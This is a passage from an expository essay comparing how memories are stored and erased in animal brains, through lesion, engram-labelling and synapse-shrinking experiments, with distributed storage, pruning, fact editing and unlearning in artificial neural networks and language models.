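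This rules out the simplest version of Hunter's objection, in which each area of cortex only receives input from one sense. It doesn't rule out a broader version, in which the visual cortex might hold a local store of something other than sights, such as the layout of a space, and running a maze might draw on several such stores. W. W. Norton puts this explanation in terms of many separate links between stimuli and responses, scattered over the brain, and mentions a related one in which the brain keeps several copies of each memory. Either would produce mass action without requiring two memories to share a connection.

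According to *Fifty years since Lashley's In search of the Engram* (2001), Lashley had concluded by 1950 that a memory trace is not an isolated path across the cortex from input to output. He had no alternative mechanism, and he joked that reviewing the evidence sometimes made him feel that "learning just is not possible".

### Small lesions with large effects

In the 1980s the American neuroscientist Richard Thompson and his colleagues found that a very small lesion could abolish a memory in rabbits. The rabbits had learned to blink at a tone that was followed by a puff of air to the eye. They lost this learned blink when the researchers destroyed part of the interpositus nucleus, a small cluster of cells deep in the cerebellum, at the back of the brain. They still blinked at the puff itself, so they could feel it and move the eyelid.

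A lesion like this might destroy the memory, or it might only cut the path from the memory to the eyelid. Krupa, Thompson and Thompson tested this in 1993 by temporarily silencing a region with a drug while the rabbits trained. When they silenced the interpositus and the cerebellar cortex just above it, the rabbits did not blink at the tone, and after the drug wore off they had to learn from the beginning. Silencing the red nucleus, which lies further along the path to the eyelid, also stopped the rabbits from blinking during training, but they blinked at the tone as soon as the drug wore off. They had evidently learned the response without being able to perform it. Together, these results are much stronger evidence about where a memory forms than a lesion alone.

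*The Role of Cerebellar Intrinsic Neuronal Excitability, Synaptic Plasticity, and Perineuronal Nets*, a 2024 review, finds evidence that the cerebellum holds the engram for this response but adds that not everyone accepts it. The result also depends on the task. In Thompson's standard procedure, the tone is still on when the puff arrives. In *Trace Eyeblink Conditioning in Mice*, Siegel, Taylor and colleagues (2015) left a gap between the signal and the puff. Three quarters of their mice could learn with a gap of 250 milliseconds, but learning then depended on at least three critical regions (the cerebellum, the amygdala and part of the prefrontal cortex) instead of one.

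The best-known human case is Henry Molaison, whom researchers called H.M. during his lifetime. In 1953 a surgeon removed the inner parts of both his temporal lobes to treat severe epilepsy. Afterwards he could not form lasting memories of events, although his personality and motor skills were largely normal (Guan, Jiang and colleagues, 2016, *How Does the Sparse Memory "Engram" Neurons Encode the Memory*). He could still learn in other ways. McClelland and Rumelhart report that he often apologised to people for not recognising them, so he had learned that his memory was poor without remembering any time it had failed. He also learned to solve the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle in which discs move between pegs, without knowing he had ever seen it.

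H.M.'s surgery took away his ability to form one kind of memory, but most of his older memories survived, so they could not have depended on the tissue he lost. In Thompson's rabbits, by contrast, the lesioned region seems to hold what they learned. Neither case rules out distributed storage on a smaller scale. The interpositus nucleus is tiny compared with the cortex, but it contains many neurons and far more synapses, and a learned blink response could be spread over all of them. Hinton and colleagues expected storage within each part of the brain to be distributed in this way.

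### Why recent memories go first

H.M.'s amnesia at first reached back only one or two years before his operation. Losses like this, which affect recent memories more than older ones, seemed to contradict superposed storage, since damage to shared connections should not selectively remove the newest memories. The pattern suggests that the brain stores recent memories separately, or at least retrieves them by a separate route. In the later theory of complementary learning systems, the hippocampus is the separate, temporary store.

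McClelland and Rumelhart kept a single store in their 1986 model, and their idea of gradual hardening can be followed in numbers. Learning adds receptors to a large number of connections. Each receptor has three sites, which the chemical factor, called gamma (γ), must hold in place until they harden, as a clamp holds a joint while the glue sets. The chance that gamma is holding a particular unhardened site is:

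$$p = \frac{\gamma}{1+\gamma}$$

A receptor works only if every site is either hardened or held. If each unhardened site is held with probability p, a receptor with u unhardened sites works with probability pᵘ. McClelland and Rumelhart set γ to 1 for a healthy brain, which makes p one half. A new receptor has three unhardened sites, so it works with probability ½ × ½ × ½, or 0.125. If damage cuts γ to a ninth of its normal level, p falls to 0.1 and a new receptor works with probability 0.001, so a fresh memory loses more than 99% of its strength. An old memory whose sites have all hardened is unaffected, even if both memories use the same connections.

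In 1975 Squire, Slater and Chace tested patients before and after electroconvulsive therapy, a treatment for depression that causes temporary amnesia. After treatment, the patients remembered recent events less well than events from three to five years earlier. The model reproduces this pattern, with memory best for events two to three years old. It also accounts for recovery. When gamma returns, memories that were at least a year old when the amnesia began recover almost completely, even after a year of amnesia. Memories from the day of the damage mostly decay within a month because they cannot harden without gamma. This fits patients with head injuries, who often regain most of what they had lost but never remember the accident.

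McClelland and Rumelhart calculated how strong a single memory would be at different ages, but did not build these assumptions into a working distributed network. They assumed that the memory was made of many small changes in shared connections. The calculation shows that graded amnesia is compatible with superposed storage, but it is not evidence that brains store memories this way. They also acknowledged that their hardening process was too slow to explain forgetting over hours, and suggested adding a faster one.

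Other evidence from amnesia supports shared storage more directly. In an experiment by Neal Cohen, people moved a lever to a stop and then tried to repeat the movement. After a delay, people with amnesia did much worse than others at repeating the last movement, but just as well when asked for the average of all the movements so far. In the blocks with long movements, for instance, they gave an average of 41.3 degrees, against 42.6 for people without amnesia. McClelland and Rumelhart got a similar result from a network of 16 units by making every change to its connections smaller. The network then retained little of each example, but what the examples had in common added up.

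This part of the comparison does not apply to language models. In the 1986 model, a synapse stores both the size of each change and how far it has hardened. A language model's weight is a single number, with no record of which part of its value training added last. Damage that acts on all the weights in the same way therefore doesn't remove recent learning more readily just because it is recent.

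### Losing half the synapses

Lashley destroyed areas of tissue measured in square millimetres. More recent work has looked at the loss of individual synapses. *Artificial hibernation reveals synaptic engram architecture associated with memory retention* (Lin, Tanaka and colleagues, *Science*, August 2026) describes a case in which a memory survived a very large loss of synapses.

Hibernating animals lose many synapses but seem to remember their companions and where they left food. Mice do not normally hibernate, but switching on a particular set of neurons puts them into a similar state. Researchers taught mice to associate a certain setting with a mild shock to the paws and, in a separate task, to find sugar pellets in a maze, then put them into artificial hibernation for two days. Synapses in the hippocampus began to disappear within 30 minutes, and more than half were gone within a day,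 according to Live Science's *Memory may not work how we thought*. WPI-IIIS's *Artificial hibernation reveals secrets of long-term memory* (2026) reports that neurons in the hippocampus also fired about 70% less.

After waking, the mice froze in the setting where they had been shocked, and they found the pellets as easily as before. The hippocampal activity patterns that represent places also survived, which suggests that the mice were not relying on a copy of the memory elsewhere in the brain.

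Large dendritic spines disappeared as readily as small ones. Spines are small bumps on the branches where a neuron receives signals, and most excitatory synapses in the hippocampus sit on them. A larger spine generally means a stronger synapse, so on the usual account of lasting memory, the large ones would be expected to survive. The spines that tended to survive were in contact with multi-synaptic boutons, which are swellings where a neuron passes its signal to several spines at once. Engram synapses clustered close together also survived.

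For comparison, the researchers kept other mice under long anaesthesia and gave them a drug that prevents synapses from strengthening. These mice also lost a great many synapses, but they lost their memories too, and their clusters were completely disrupted. This makes it unlikely that mice can lose just any half of their hippocampal synapses and still remember. It does not prove that the clusters hold the memory, since the anaesthesia and the drug could have damaged memory in other ways. The researchers say only that the arrangement of synapses is "associated with" retention. Tanaka's group hopes to test the idea by altering the clusters directly.

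Another possibility is that the brain rebuilt what it had lost. The mice were tested after waking, not when they had the fewest synapses. The researchers photographed the same branches before, during and twice after hibernation, and checked whether spines regrew at their old positions more often than chance would predict. If they did, something other than the lost synapses must have preserved those positions, such as the branch itself or the surviving neighbours. A memory could then outlast most of the synapses that expressed it. In an artificial network, by contrast, a deleted weight does not grow back without further training.

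In *Synaptic architecture of a memory engram in the mouse hippocampus* (2025), Uytiepo, Zhu and colleagues labelled neurons that were active while mice learned to fear a place. A week later, they used electron microscopes to reconstruct blocks of hippocampus with about 200,000 synapses each. The labelled neurons showed no strong preference for connecting with one another, although Hebb's theory predicts extra or stronger connections between neurons that were active together. They also had about as many spines and boutons as their neighbours. But the labelled neurons on the sending side had more multi-synaptic boutons, with more complex shapes, whether or not the receiving neurons had been active during learning. Some individual synapses had also grown, but only in restricted places.

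Together these studies complicate the comparison between a synapse's strength and a weight. Tanaka does not dispute that strengthening synapses is important for forming memories. But if keeping a memory depends more on which neurons connect and how their synapses cluster, then synaptic strengths alone would not fully explain how the memory is kept. In a language model, the layout of the network is fixed before training, so everything the model learns in training is in the values of its weights.

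### Deleting connections at random

It is easy to calculate how much random damage a superposed network can take. Consider again a Hopfield network with N units that stores P random patterns in its shared connections, and delete a randomly chosen fraction q of the connections. Each unit now receives only the remaining share of its correct signal, 1 − q. The crosstalk also shrinks, but by less. It is a sum of many random terms that partly cancel, so its typical size falls only to √(1 − q) of what it was. The noise relative to the signal becomes:

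$$\sqrt{\frac{P}{(1-q)\,N}}$$

Deleting connections therefore has the same effect on this ratio as storing the same memories in a smaller network. For 1,000 units and 50 patterns, the formula gives the following:

| Connections deleted | Noise relative to signal | Units that come out wrong in one step |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.22 | About 4 in a million |
| Half | 0.32 | About 8 in 10,000 |
| Three quarters | 0.45 | About 1 in 80 |
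| Nine tenths | 0.71 | About 1 in 13 |

Removing half of the network's connections barely increases its errors, but removing more makes them rise quickly. The damage affects all 50 patterns about equally. Lashley's rats showed a roughly similar curve, with little effect from small lesions and a steep decline as the lesions got larger.

On this calculation, the hibernating mice would be expected to keep their memories even without special clusters, because a network that superposes far fewer memories than it can hold should survive the random loss of half its connections. It is harder to explain why the anaesthetised mice, which also lost many synapses, forgot. Either they lost enough synapses to pass the steep part of the curve, or it matters which synapses are lost.

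A knife or a stroke removes connections that lie next to one another, not a random selection. *Patterns of Functional Damage in Neural Network Models of Associative Memory*, a 1995 analysis of networks laid out in space, predicted that several small lesions would impair recall more than one lesion of the same total size. So even in a fully distributed memory, the impairment depends on how the damage is spread as well as on its total amount, which Lashley measured.

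Trained language models can also keep working after losing many of their weights. In 2023 Frantar and Alistarh introduced SparseGPT, a method for pruning, or removing weights to make a model smaller and reduce the computation it needs. They set up to 60% of the weights to zero in models with about 175 billion weights, with very little effect on how well the models predicted text. However, SparseGPT chooses the weights whose loss does least harm, rather than removing weights at random, and adjusts the remaining ones to compensate. The result shows that a large part of the weights is dispensable, which is evidence against the idea that every weight carries a share of everything the model has learned.

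Yu and colleagues came closer to random deletion in *Language Models are Super Mario*, also from 2023. They randomly deleted 90% of the changes that fine-tuning had made to a model's weights and multiplied the rest by ten. The model usually kept the abilities it had gained from fine-tuning, and some larger models still kept them with 99% deleted. In the calculation above, deleting nine tenths of the connections leaves a tenth of the signal, and multiplying by ten makes up for that loss. In this case, random deletion in a real language model therefore had much the same effect as the simple theory of superposed storage predicts.

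Average scores can hide the loss of particular items. Hooker and colleagues found in 2019 that pruning image classifiers barely changed their overall accuracy but made them much worse on a small set of images, which tended to be unusual or hard to classify. Items that were rare in the training data may have less support in the network's weights and be lost early.

### A few weights that matter a great deal

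Some individual weights are essential. In *The Super Weight in Large Language Models* (2024), Mengxia Yu and colleagues showed that deleting a single weight from a model with seven billion weights could leave it unable to produce meaningful text. Its accuracy on multiple-choice tests fell to the level of guessing. Deleting thousands of other unusually large weights, including some larger than this one, did far less harm.

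The critical weight is in an early layer, where it produces one extremely large activation that later layers carry forward. Without this weight, the model puts too much probability on common words such as "the". *Unveiling Super Experts in Mixture-of-Experts Large Language Models*, a 2025 study by Su and colleagues, found a similar effect from removing larger groups of weights. The models it examined divide many of their weights among thousands of small subnetworks, called experts, and use only a few for each word. Removing three of the more than 6,000 experts in one model made it repeat itself and produce nothing useful.

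The super weight is closer to something that all recall depends on than to a store of the language model's knowledge. Deleting it leaves the other seven billion weights unchanged, and restoring it restores the model. All fresh memories depend on gamma in the 1986 model in much the same way. Deleting the super weight is useless for removing a single fact because it disrupts all recall at once.

A distributed network can therefore survive the loss of most of its weights or collapse after losing one, depending on which weights they are. Similarly, when a small lesion abolishes a memory in an animal, the lost tissue may have held the memory or may only have been necessary for using it. Thompson's group needed the drug experiment to tell which.

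### How far simulated damage can be trusted

Researchers have long damaged artificial networks to imitate brain injuries. Guest, Caso and Cooper (2020), in *On Simulating Neural Damage in Connectionist Networks*, compared the main ways of doing this: cutting connections, removing whole units, adding random noise to the weights or activations, and shrinking all the weights by the same factor. Most earlier work had used one of these methods and assumed that the choice did not matter.

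The kind of damage mattered a good deal in a well-known model of how people know what things are. Some patients with brain inflammation from the herpes virus have more trouble naming animals than man-made objects, while patients with semantic dementia, a disease that gradually destroys knowledge of meanings, tend to have trouble with both. Lambon Ralph and colleagues proposed in 2007 that the two conditions damage the same network in different ways. In their simulation, adding noise to the weights hurt the naming of animals most, while cutting connections hurt naming in general.

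Guest and colleagues reproduced this result with the same set of training items. When they instead trained the network on the items from an earlier version of the model, cutting connections impaired the naming of objects more than that of animals. The difference came largely from how many features the items in each category had. Animals with more features withstood the cuts better, for reasons unrelated to the disease.

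In another model, the outcome depended on an even smaller choice, the range of the random values given to the weights before training. Guest and colleagues found that severe cutting reversed which category was more impaired when the starting weights were between −0.01 and 0.01, but not when they were between −0.1 and 0.1. The original paper on this model had not mentioned the range.

However, in a third model, which learned the steps of making tea and coffee, every kind of damage except shrinking the weights had much the same effect. Guest and colleagues suggest that the kind of damage matters when the behaviour under test depends on statistical differences between the training items. A general finding, such as gradual decline, is therefore more reliable than a finding about which memories are lost first. To predict what a damaged network will lose, one has to know what it was trained on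 as well as how it was damaged.

### Random damage and chosen removal

The Hopfield network with 50 patterns keeps all of them when it loses half its connections at random, but a single subtraction removes any one of them exactly. High resistance to random damage therefore doesn't imply any resistance to deliberate removal. Random deletion weakens every memory's signal by the same proportion and leaves it above the noise, while subtraction removes one memory's entire signal.

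Resistance to random damage does not show that memories share connections. If a brain kept ten copies of a memory in separate places, and each place had an independent one-in-two chance of being destroyed, all ten copies would be lost only about once in a thousand cases. The memory would look as robust as one that shares connections with others, but a surgeon who knew the ten places could remove it without damaging anything else.

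So a language model's tolerance of pruning does not explain why trained knowledge can be hard to delete from it. The two-item network that learned from its errors is a better comparison. It has only two weights, so it would tolerate very little random damage, but its items are still hard to separate because training adjusted them to each other.

To tell whether removal works, researchers must measure how much of the chosen memory is gone and how much else was lost with it. Lashley could relate the loss of a habit to the amount of cortex he destroyed, but he had no way to target one habit and spare another in the same tissue. That requires marking the cells or synapses involved in a memory as the animal forms it.

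## Erasing one chosen memory in a mouse or a model

After a neuron has been very active, it briefly switches on certain genes, including c-Fos and Arc. Researchers can attach another gene to the same switch, so that active neurons also make the protein it encodes. Some of these proteins glow, which shows where the active cells were. Others are channels that make a cell fire when light reaches it through an optical fibre. Researchers often feed mice doxycycline, a drug that blocks the labelling, and withdraw it before training to restrict the labelling to the time of learning.

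### Four tests for an engram

*Memory engrams* (Josselyn and Tonegawa, 2020) describes an early use of this method by Mark Mayford's group. Mice learned that a tone came before a shock, and the researchers labelled the cells active during training. Three days later they put the mice back in the training box and stained the cells that became active there. In part of the amygdala, a region important for fear, the two sets of cells overlapped more than chance would predict.

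An overlap like this does not show that the cells carry the memory, since they might only respond to the box. *AI Engram* lists four criteria that it takes from neuroscience reviews, including Josselyn and Tonegawa's:

- Specificity: the trace serves the chosen memory and stays out of unrelated ones.
- Reactivation: recalling the memory brings back the activity that went with learning it.
- Sufficiency: switching the trace on artificially produces recall.
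- Necessity: blocking or removing the trace prevents recall.

Susumu Tonegawa's laboratory ran the best-known test of whether activating the cells of a memory is enough to trigger recall. The researchers shocked mice in one box and added a light-sensitive channel to the cells that were active at the time in the dentate gyrus, part of the hippocampus. When they later turned on the light in a different box, where nothing bad had happened, the mice froze. The same stimulation had no effect when the researchers had silenced CA1, a region further along the same pathway, during training so that the mice did not learn. This suggests that the freezing came from the memory and not from an inborn circuit.

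Other neuroscientists list different criteria. Josselyn and Tonegawa's fourth kind of evidence is mimicry, in which researchers implant a memory of something that never happened and test whether the animal acts on it. Guan and colleagues also require that the cells change physically during learning. The four criteria in *AI Engram* do not cover how the trace formed, which matters when someone applies them to a model.

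### One memory in more than a hundred regions

Most early studies looked for engram cells in one region at a time. Roy, Park and colleagues (2022), in *Brain-wide mapping reveals that engrams for a single memory are distributed*, searched 247 regions of the mouse brain for the memory of a box where the animal had received a shock. They labelled active cells in 26 mice. Some mice were being trained at the time, some were recalling the memory the next day, and some had stayed in their home cages. The researchers then made the brains transparent and used a program to count the labelled cells.

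In 117 regions, both training and recall activated significantly more cells than staying in the home cage did. In a second experiment, 88 regions had more individual cells that were active during both training and recall than chance would predict. About 60% of the regions identified by one method were also identified by the other.

The counts do not show that the cells contribute to the memory, so these regions are only candidates. Roy and colleagues tested twelve regions by stimulating the labelled cells with light. In nine of them, stimulation made mice freeze in a neutral box, and no one had previously linked seven of those nine to this kind of engram. Stimulating randomly labelled cells in those seven regions had no such effect. The three regions that failed the test were two sensory areas that had also scored low on the earlier measures and a part of the thalamus where natural recall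 had not reactivated the labelled cells. Stimulating cells in CA1 produced recall at 4 flashes per second but not at 20, so a region can fail the test because the experimenter used the wrong rate.

Even the successful tests leave some doubt about whether the labeled cells store the memory. When a mouse freezes during training, the cells that produce freezing are active, so the method would label them too. Stimulating them later could make the mouse freeze even if the memory were stored elsewhere. The control with random cells doesn't rule this out, because random cells are less likely to belong to the freezing circuit.

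Recall was stronger when Roy and colleagues activated several groups of labelled cells at once than when they activated fewer. This fits a memory with parts in many places, but it doesn't show that memories share connections or that preventing recall requires destroying all the parts. According to Josselyn and Tonegawa, cells in different regions probably hold different components of the memory, with the hippocampus representing the box and the amygdala the fear. If recall needs all the components, removing one may be enough to prevent it.

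### Killing the cells that won

In *Selective erasure of a fear memory* (2009), Jin-Hee Han and colleagues removed a fear memory by killing cells in one region, the lateral amygdala. They didn't have to search for the cells that stored the memory, because they had influenced beforehand which cells would store it.

Josselyn (2010), in *Continuing the search for the engram*, explains how her laboratory erased a chosen memory in mice. Neurons in the amygdala compete to take part in a new memory, and those with more of the protein CREB tend to be selected, probably because they fire more easily. The laboratory used a virus to raise CREB in a small, random share of the neurons. In normal mice, these neurons were three times as likely as their neighbours to be active after training or recall.

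The same virus also made the cells vulnerable to diphtheria toxin. Mice have no working receptor for this toxin, so it normally doesn't harm their cells. Han and colleagues used mice with a dormant gene for the receptor, and the virus switched this gene on in the cells it infected. Injecting the toxin at any later time then killed only those cells.

Mice that had learned to fear a tone froze much less after the injection, and they still showed little fear when tested 2, 5 and 12 days later. Killing a similar number of random cells left the memory intact, so the loss of amygdala cells alone did not explain the effect. The memory also survived when the virus raised CREB only after training, too late for those cells to become part of it. The mice could learn the fear again, so they could still hear the tone, feel the shock and freeze.

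Han and colleagues concluded that the memory had probably gone for good. They needed to test the mice for so long because a silenced memory can look much like a destroyed one on the day of a test, as a related experiment shows. Yu Zhou and colleagues gave neurons with extra CREB a receptor that let a drug quieten them, instead of killing them. According to *The first two decades of CREB-memory research*, the mice remembered poorly while the drug was acting and normally without it.

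The retraining test doesn't show whether any of the memory remained. A mouse with a partial memory might learn faster than one with none, but Josselyn compares the retrained mice with control mice that had never lost the memory, not with new mice. Both groups ended up with equally high fear. Josselyn also says the full memory could include other amygdala cells and other parts of the brain.

Killing a cell destroys all its connections, including any that serve other memories. Josselyn checked whether the mice could learn afterwards, but not what happened to older memories that used the same cells. A more precise method has to work on synapses.

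### Shrinking recently enlarged synapses

Learning enlarges some dendritic spines and creates new ones. Akiko Hayashi-Takagi, Haruo Kasai and colleagues designed a protein that collects in these spines and shrinks them under blue light. According to the University of Tokyo's *Labeling and erasing synaptic memory traces in the brain* (2015), the team put the gene for this protein into most neurons of the mouse motor cortex before training. The mice practised on a rotating rod until they could stay on it longer. Blue light then shrank the labelled spines, and the improvement disappeared.

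*Neuronal Activity at Synapse Resolution* reports that a skill the mice had learned earlier survived, so the light had not simply damaged their movements. The labelled spines lay in 10–20% of the neurons, with about 100 in each, according to the University of North Carolina's *Erasing memories of mice with a beam of light*. The erased skill therefore depended on very many synapses, but the experimenters could light up the whole area and rely on the label to select the targets, without having to locate each one.

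Light disrupted the skill when applied immediately after training or a day later, but not two days later, according to *The Role of Rac GTPase in Dendritic Spine Morphogenesis and Memory*. The protein labels recent growth, so it can identify a memory only while that memory accounts for most of the recent growth. Hayashi-Takagi and colleagues suggest that by the second day the labeled spines had grown spontaneously rather than through learning.

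### Two memories in the same cells

The mouse experiment most relevant to superposed storage is by Kareem Abdou, Kaoru Inokuchi and colleagues, who removed one of two memories that shared amygdala cells. According to JST (2018), the Japanese agency that funded the experiment, mice learned to fear two tones, 7 kHz and 2 kHz, five hours apart. Because the two events were so close in time, the memories recruited many of the same cells in the lateral amygdala. The tones activated different cells in the auditory cortex, which sends signals about sounds to the amygdala.

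In one version, the researchers played one tone to make the mice recall the memory tied to it, then injected them with one substance that blocks the production of new proteins and another that speeds up the breakdown of old cell components. The mice lost their fear of that tone but still feared the other tone. The memory had to be recalled first because recall seems to make a memory changeable, a process called reconsolidation.

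In another version, the researchers used pulses of light to weaken the synapses connecting the cells for the 7 kHz tone to the shared amygdala cells. Neuroscientists call such lasting weakening long-term depression, or LTD. Again the mice lost their fear of one tone and kept their fear of the other.

So two memories can share cells and still be separable. But this is a fairly easy case, as a network with two inputs and one output can illustrate. The two tones are the inputs (1, 0) and (0, 1), and both should produce an output of 1, which stands for fear. The network learns the weights (1, 1). Both memories use the same output unit, but each has its own connection to it. Setting the first weight to zero therefore leaves (0, 1), exactly the weights the network would have had if it had learned only the second tone.

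The earlier two-item network, with the overlapping cues (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8), had the weights (1, 0.5). Setting its first weight to zero reduces the output for item 1 to 0, but it also reduces the output for item 2 from 1 to 0.4, because both items use that weight. Abdou and colleagues could separate memories that shared cells because the important synapses were different. They did not separate two memories superposed in the same synapses.

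It is also uncertain whether weakening synapses erases a memory. *What is memory?* describes an experiment in which light-induced LTD in the amygdala weakened a learned fear, and light that strengthened the same cells' synapses brought it back. Something must have survived the weakening, perhaps the pattern of connections between cells. Abdou's team tried to revive the memory by stimulating the inputs to the amygdala with light. The fear returned in mice given only the drug that blocks protein production, but not in mice given the combined drug treatment. This makes it more plausible that the combined treatment erased the memory than behaviour alone would.

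*Synaptic plasticity-dependent competition rule influences memory formation* reports that inducing LTD about five minutes after training left a fear memory intact, while inducing it after 30 minutes or a day impaired the memory. The early LTD seems to have made the brain rely on other synapses for the memory, so weakening the marked synapses too soon may move a memory instead of erasing it.

These experiments show that an experimenter can remove a distributed memory without knowing in advance where all of it is. But each team prepared the animals before training, with a virus or an engineered gene, so that it could later act on the right cells or synapses. Developers do not normally label what a language model learns from each document, although some newer methods mark knowledge during training. Unlike neuroscientists, however, they can run the material through the finished model as often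 as necessary and record every activation without changing any weights.

### Early attempts to edit a fact

ROME, or rank-one model editing, was an early attempt to use this access. Kevin Meng and colleagues introduced it in 2022 to change one fact in a language model without retraining the model. An example given in ICLR Blogposts is making a model place the Eiffel Tower in Rome.

Meng and colleagues first had to find the fact. They recorded the model's activations on a prompt about the Eiffel Tower, then copied them, one layer at a time, into a run that would otherwise have produced a different answer. If the model answered "Paris", the copied layer carried the information. By this test, the information was in the middle layers, in blocks called multilayer perceptrons, at the last token of the tower's name.

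The second step treats the weights W in one of these blocks as a store that turns a key k into a value v = Wk, much as the sight of a rose leads to its smell. Let k_A be the key for the Eiffel Tower and v_B a value that makes the model answer "Rome". The edit adds this change to the weights:

$$\Delta W = \eta\,(v_B - W k_A)\,k_A^{\top} C^{-1}$$

The part in brackets is the difference between the desired value and the current one. Multiplying it by the key gives the delta rule. C summarises how the model's other keys vary, and multiplying by its inverse steers the change away from directions common among those keys. The number η sets the size of the change.

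Suppose this rule is applied to the two-item network with weights (1, 0.5), with C built from both cues and η chosen so that the edit reaches its target exactly. Changing the output for item 1 to 0 produces the weights (0, 1.25). Item 2 still gives 1, so the edit is precise. But a network trained only on item 2 would have the weights (0.6, 0.8) and give 0.6 for item 1's cue. Setting the target to 0.6 instead of 0 produces exactly those weights. In this small network, editing can therefore remove item 1 perfectly, provided that the engineer knows what the retrained network would output for item 1's cue, which depends on both items.

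In *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023), Peter Hase and colleagues tested whether edits work best in the layers where tracing indicates a fact is stored. The choice of layer had a large effect on an edit's success, but the tracing results were almost unrelated to which layers worked.

This is possible partly because information passes through many layers before the model answers, and an edit at any of several points can change the answer. The same problem arises in animals. Silencing the red nucleus stopped Thompson's rabbits from blinking at the tone, although they had formed the memory elsewhere. A successful edit shows that the edited weights can control an answer, but it is weaker evidence than it may seem that the model stores the fact there.

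ROME and its successor MEMIT, which can insert many facts at once, usually change one to six layers. Later methods calculate changes to more of the network. *AI Engram*, published at a major machine learning conference in 2026, describes a method that changes the main weight matrices in every layer and is designed to meet the neuroscientists' four criteria.

### How *AI Engram* calculates a trace

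The method begins with a target set containing material to remove, such as pictures of cats, and a reference set containing material to keep, such as pictures of everything else. The engineer runs both sets through the trained network and records the inputs that reach each layer. For each layer, these inputs form the columns of two matrices, X⁺ for the target set and X⁻ for the reference set.

For each layer, the method looks for a part of the weights, W⁺, that does the layer's work on the target and does nothing on the reference. If W is the full set of weights in that layer, this means making the following sum as small as possible:

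$$\lVert (W - W^{+})X^{+}\rVert^2 + \lVert W^{+}X^{-}\rVert^2$$

The first term is small when W⁺ has the same effect on the target inputs as the full weights. The second is small when W⁺ has no effect on the reference inputs. Setting the derivative to zero gives the condition (W⁺ − W)S⁺ + W⁺S⁻ = 0, where S⁺ = X⁺X⁺ᵀ and S⁻ = X⁻X⁻ᵀ. These are the input covariances, tables that record how strongly each pair of inputs is active together. Solving for W⁺ gives the formula in the paper:

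$$W^{+} = W S^{+}\,(S^{+} + S^{-})^{\dagger}$$

The dagger marks a pseudoinverse, a version of the inverse that ignores directions in which there was no activity. To remove the target, the engineer subtracts the trace W⁺, scaled by a strength α, so the new weights are W − αW⁺. Setting α = 1 subtracts the whole trace.

For a single direction in the layer's inputs, W⁺ contains all of the layer's response if only the target uses the direction, none if only the reference uses it, and the target's share if both do. If the target makes up a tenth of the examples and uses the direction as strongly as the others do, its share is one tenth, so subtracting the trace barely affects what the network does with anything common to all the material.

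This soft division causes only slight damage to related things. In the paper's experiment, removing one class at a time from a network trained on 100 kinds of picture lowered accuracy on closely related classes, such as oak trees after the removal of maples, by an average of 0.8 percentage points. Accuracy on unrelated classes hardly fell. Within a group of related classes, accuracy fell most for those most similar to the target, as one would expect if the network used some of the same weights for both.

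In the two-item network, the formula gives (1, −0.75) as the trace of item 1. Subtracting the whole trace removes too much and produces (0, 1.25), the same weights as a ROME edit with a target of 0. Subtracting only 40% of it produces (0.6, 0.8), the weights of the retrained network.

### Pictures and invented authors

The paper's main comparison on pictures uses CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, and removes the first class, aeroplanes. One measure of success compares the model's accuracy with that of a retrained model on the removed class, the remaining classes and new pictures, and combines the results into one score with a maximum of 1. The other measures how far pictures of the removed class still form a separate cluster inside the network, and the aim is to come close to the retrained model's value.

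| Model | Match with the retrained model's accuracy | Clustering of the removed class |
|---|---|---|
| Retrained without aeroplanes | 0.999 | 0.410 |
| Further training on the other nine classes | 0.952 | 0.547 |
| Trace subtracted at α = 0.6 | 0.984 | 0.611 |
| Trace subtracted at α = 1 | 0.930 | 0.379 |

At α = 0.6, the model behaved more like the retrained one than a model from any competing method did. However, the removed class still stood out more clearly inside the network than it did in the retrained model or in a model that had only received further training on the other classes. Full subtraction brought the internal measure close to its target but made the behaviour worse. The setting with the best behaviour therefore seems to have left more of the removed class in the network's internal activity than full subtraction did.

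The choice of 0.6 also depended on information that a developer wouldn't normally have. Of the values of α tried, it gave the best match to the retrained model, but the purpose of unlearning is to avoid training that model. The competing methods were tuned in the same way, so the comparison is fair. On a similar collection with 100 classes, the best value was 1.6. The two-item network illustrates why full subtraction need not be best, but it can't be used to predict the right strength for a deep network.

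For language models, the paper uses TOFU, a test built from questions and answers about invented authors, so a model can only have learned about them from the test's own training material. The researchers fine-tuned Llama-3.2-1B, a small model with about 1.2 billion weights, on all of this material and then tried to remove a tenth of it from the model. They compared the result with a model fine-tuned on only the other nine tenths.

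Exact memorisation measures how many tokens in the model's answers match the original answers. The paper rescales it so that the original fine-tuned model scores 1 and the retrained comparison model scores 0. The method lowered the score to 0.028, while the best of the iterative methods, which remove material through many rounds of training, reached 0.095. A score of 0.028 means that the model moved about 97% of the way from the fine-tuned model's score to the retrained model's, not that it still gave 2.8% of the original answers.

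The privacy score was much worse, at 0.65 against 0.95 for AltPO, the best iterative method. This score is based on membership inference attacks, which use a model's confidence in a text to infer whether the text was in its training data. A score of 1 means the attacks cannot distinguish the unlearned model from the comparison model on the removed material. The method's lowest score on any of the four attacks was 0.48, which corresponds to the attack ranking a random pair of cases correctly either about 76% or about 24% of the time, where guessing would give 50%.

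It counts against the method if the model is either too confident or too unsure about the removed material compared with the retrained model. The two-item network is too unsure when its output for item 1 drops to 0 instead of 0.6. The privacy score alone doesn't show which failure occurred in Llama, but either would be a sign that the model's training history differed from the retrained one's.

The method also kept slightly less of the model's general usefulness than AltPO did, with a score of 0.93 against 0.99. Its main advantage is speed. The paper estimates that it needs about a thirtieth of the computation of iterative unlearning, and it takes about two minutes on one processor. Once an engineer has calculated a trace for each subject, removing another combination of subjects only takes a new subtraction. The paper recommends the method for such cases, or for studying a model's structure,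 but not as a replacement for iterative unlearning.

### Whether the subtracted part held the memory

Subtracting the trace from only Llama's query, key and gate weights gave an overall score of 0.82, the same as subtracting it from every layer. Subtracting it from everything except those weights gave 0.24. *AI Engram* concludes that the memory resides in the query, key and gate weights.

Changing query, key and gate weights could also produce this result by stopping the model from retrieving what it had learned about an author, even if most of that information were stored elsewhere. Query and key weights determine which earlier words the model draws on at each point, and gate weights control which units pass their signals on. Hase and colleagues' result is a reason for caution here, since the best place to edit a fact may not be where it is stored.

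It is also unclear whether the trace is what the model learned from the TOFU material. The most direct way to find what it learned would be to start from the difference between the weights before and after fine-tuning, but using this difference in the paper's formula reduced exact memorisation only to 0.617. The formula worked well only with the model's entire weights, which also contain everything from its original training. According to the paper, a proper calculation from the difference would have to adjust the layers in sequence, which would take too much computation for a model of this size.

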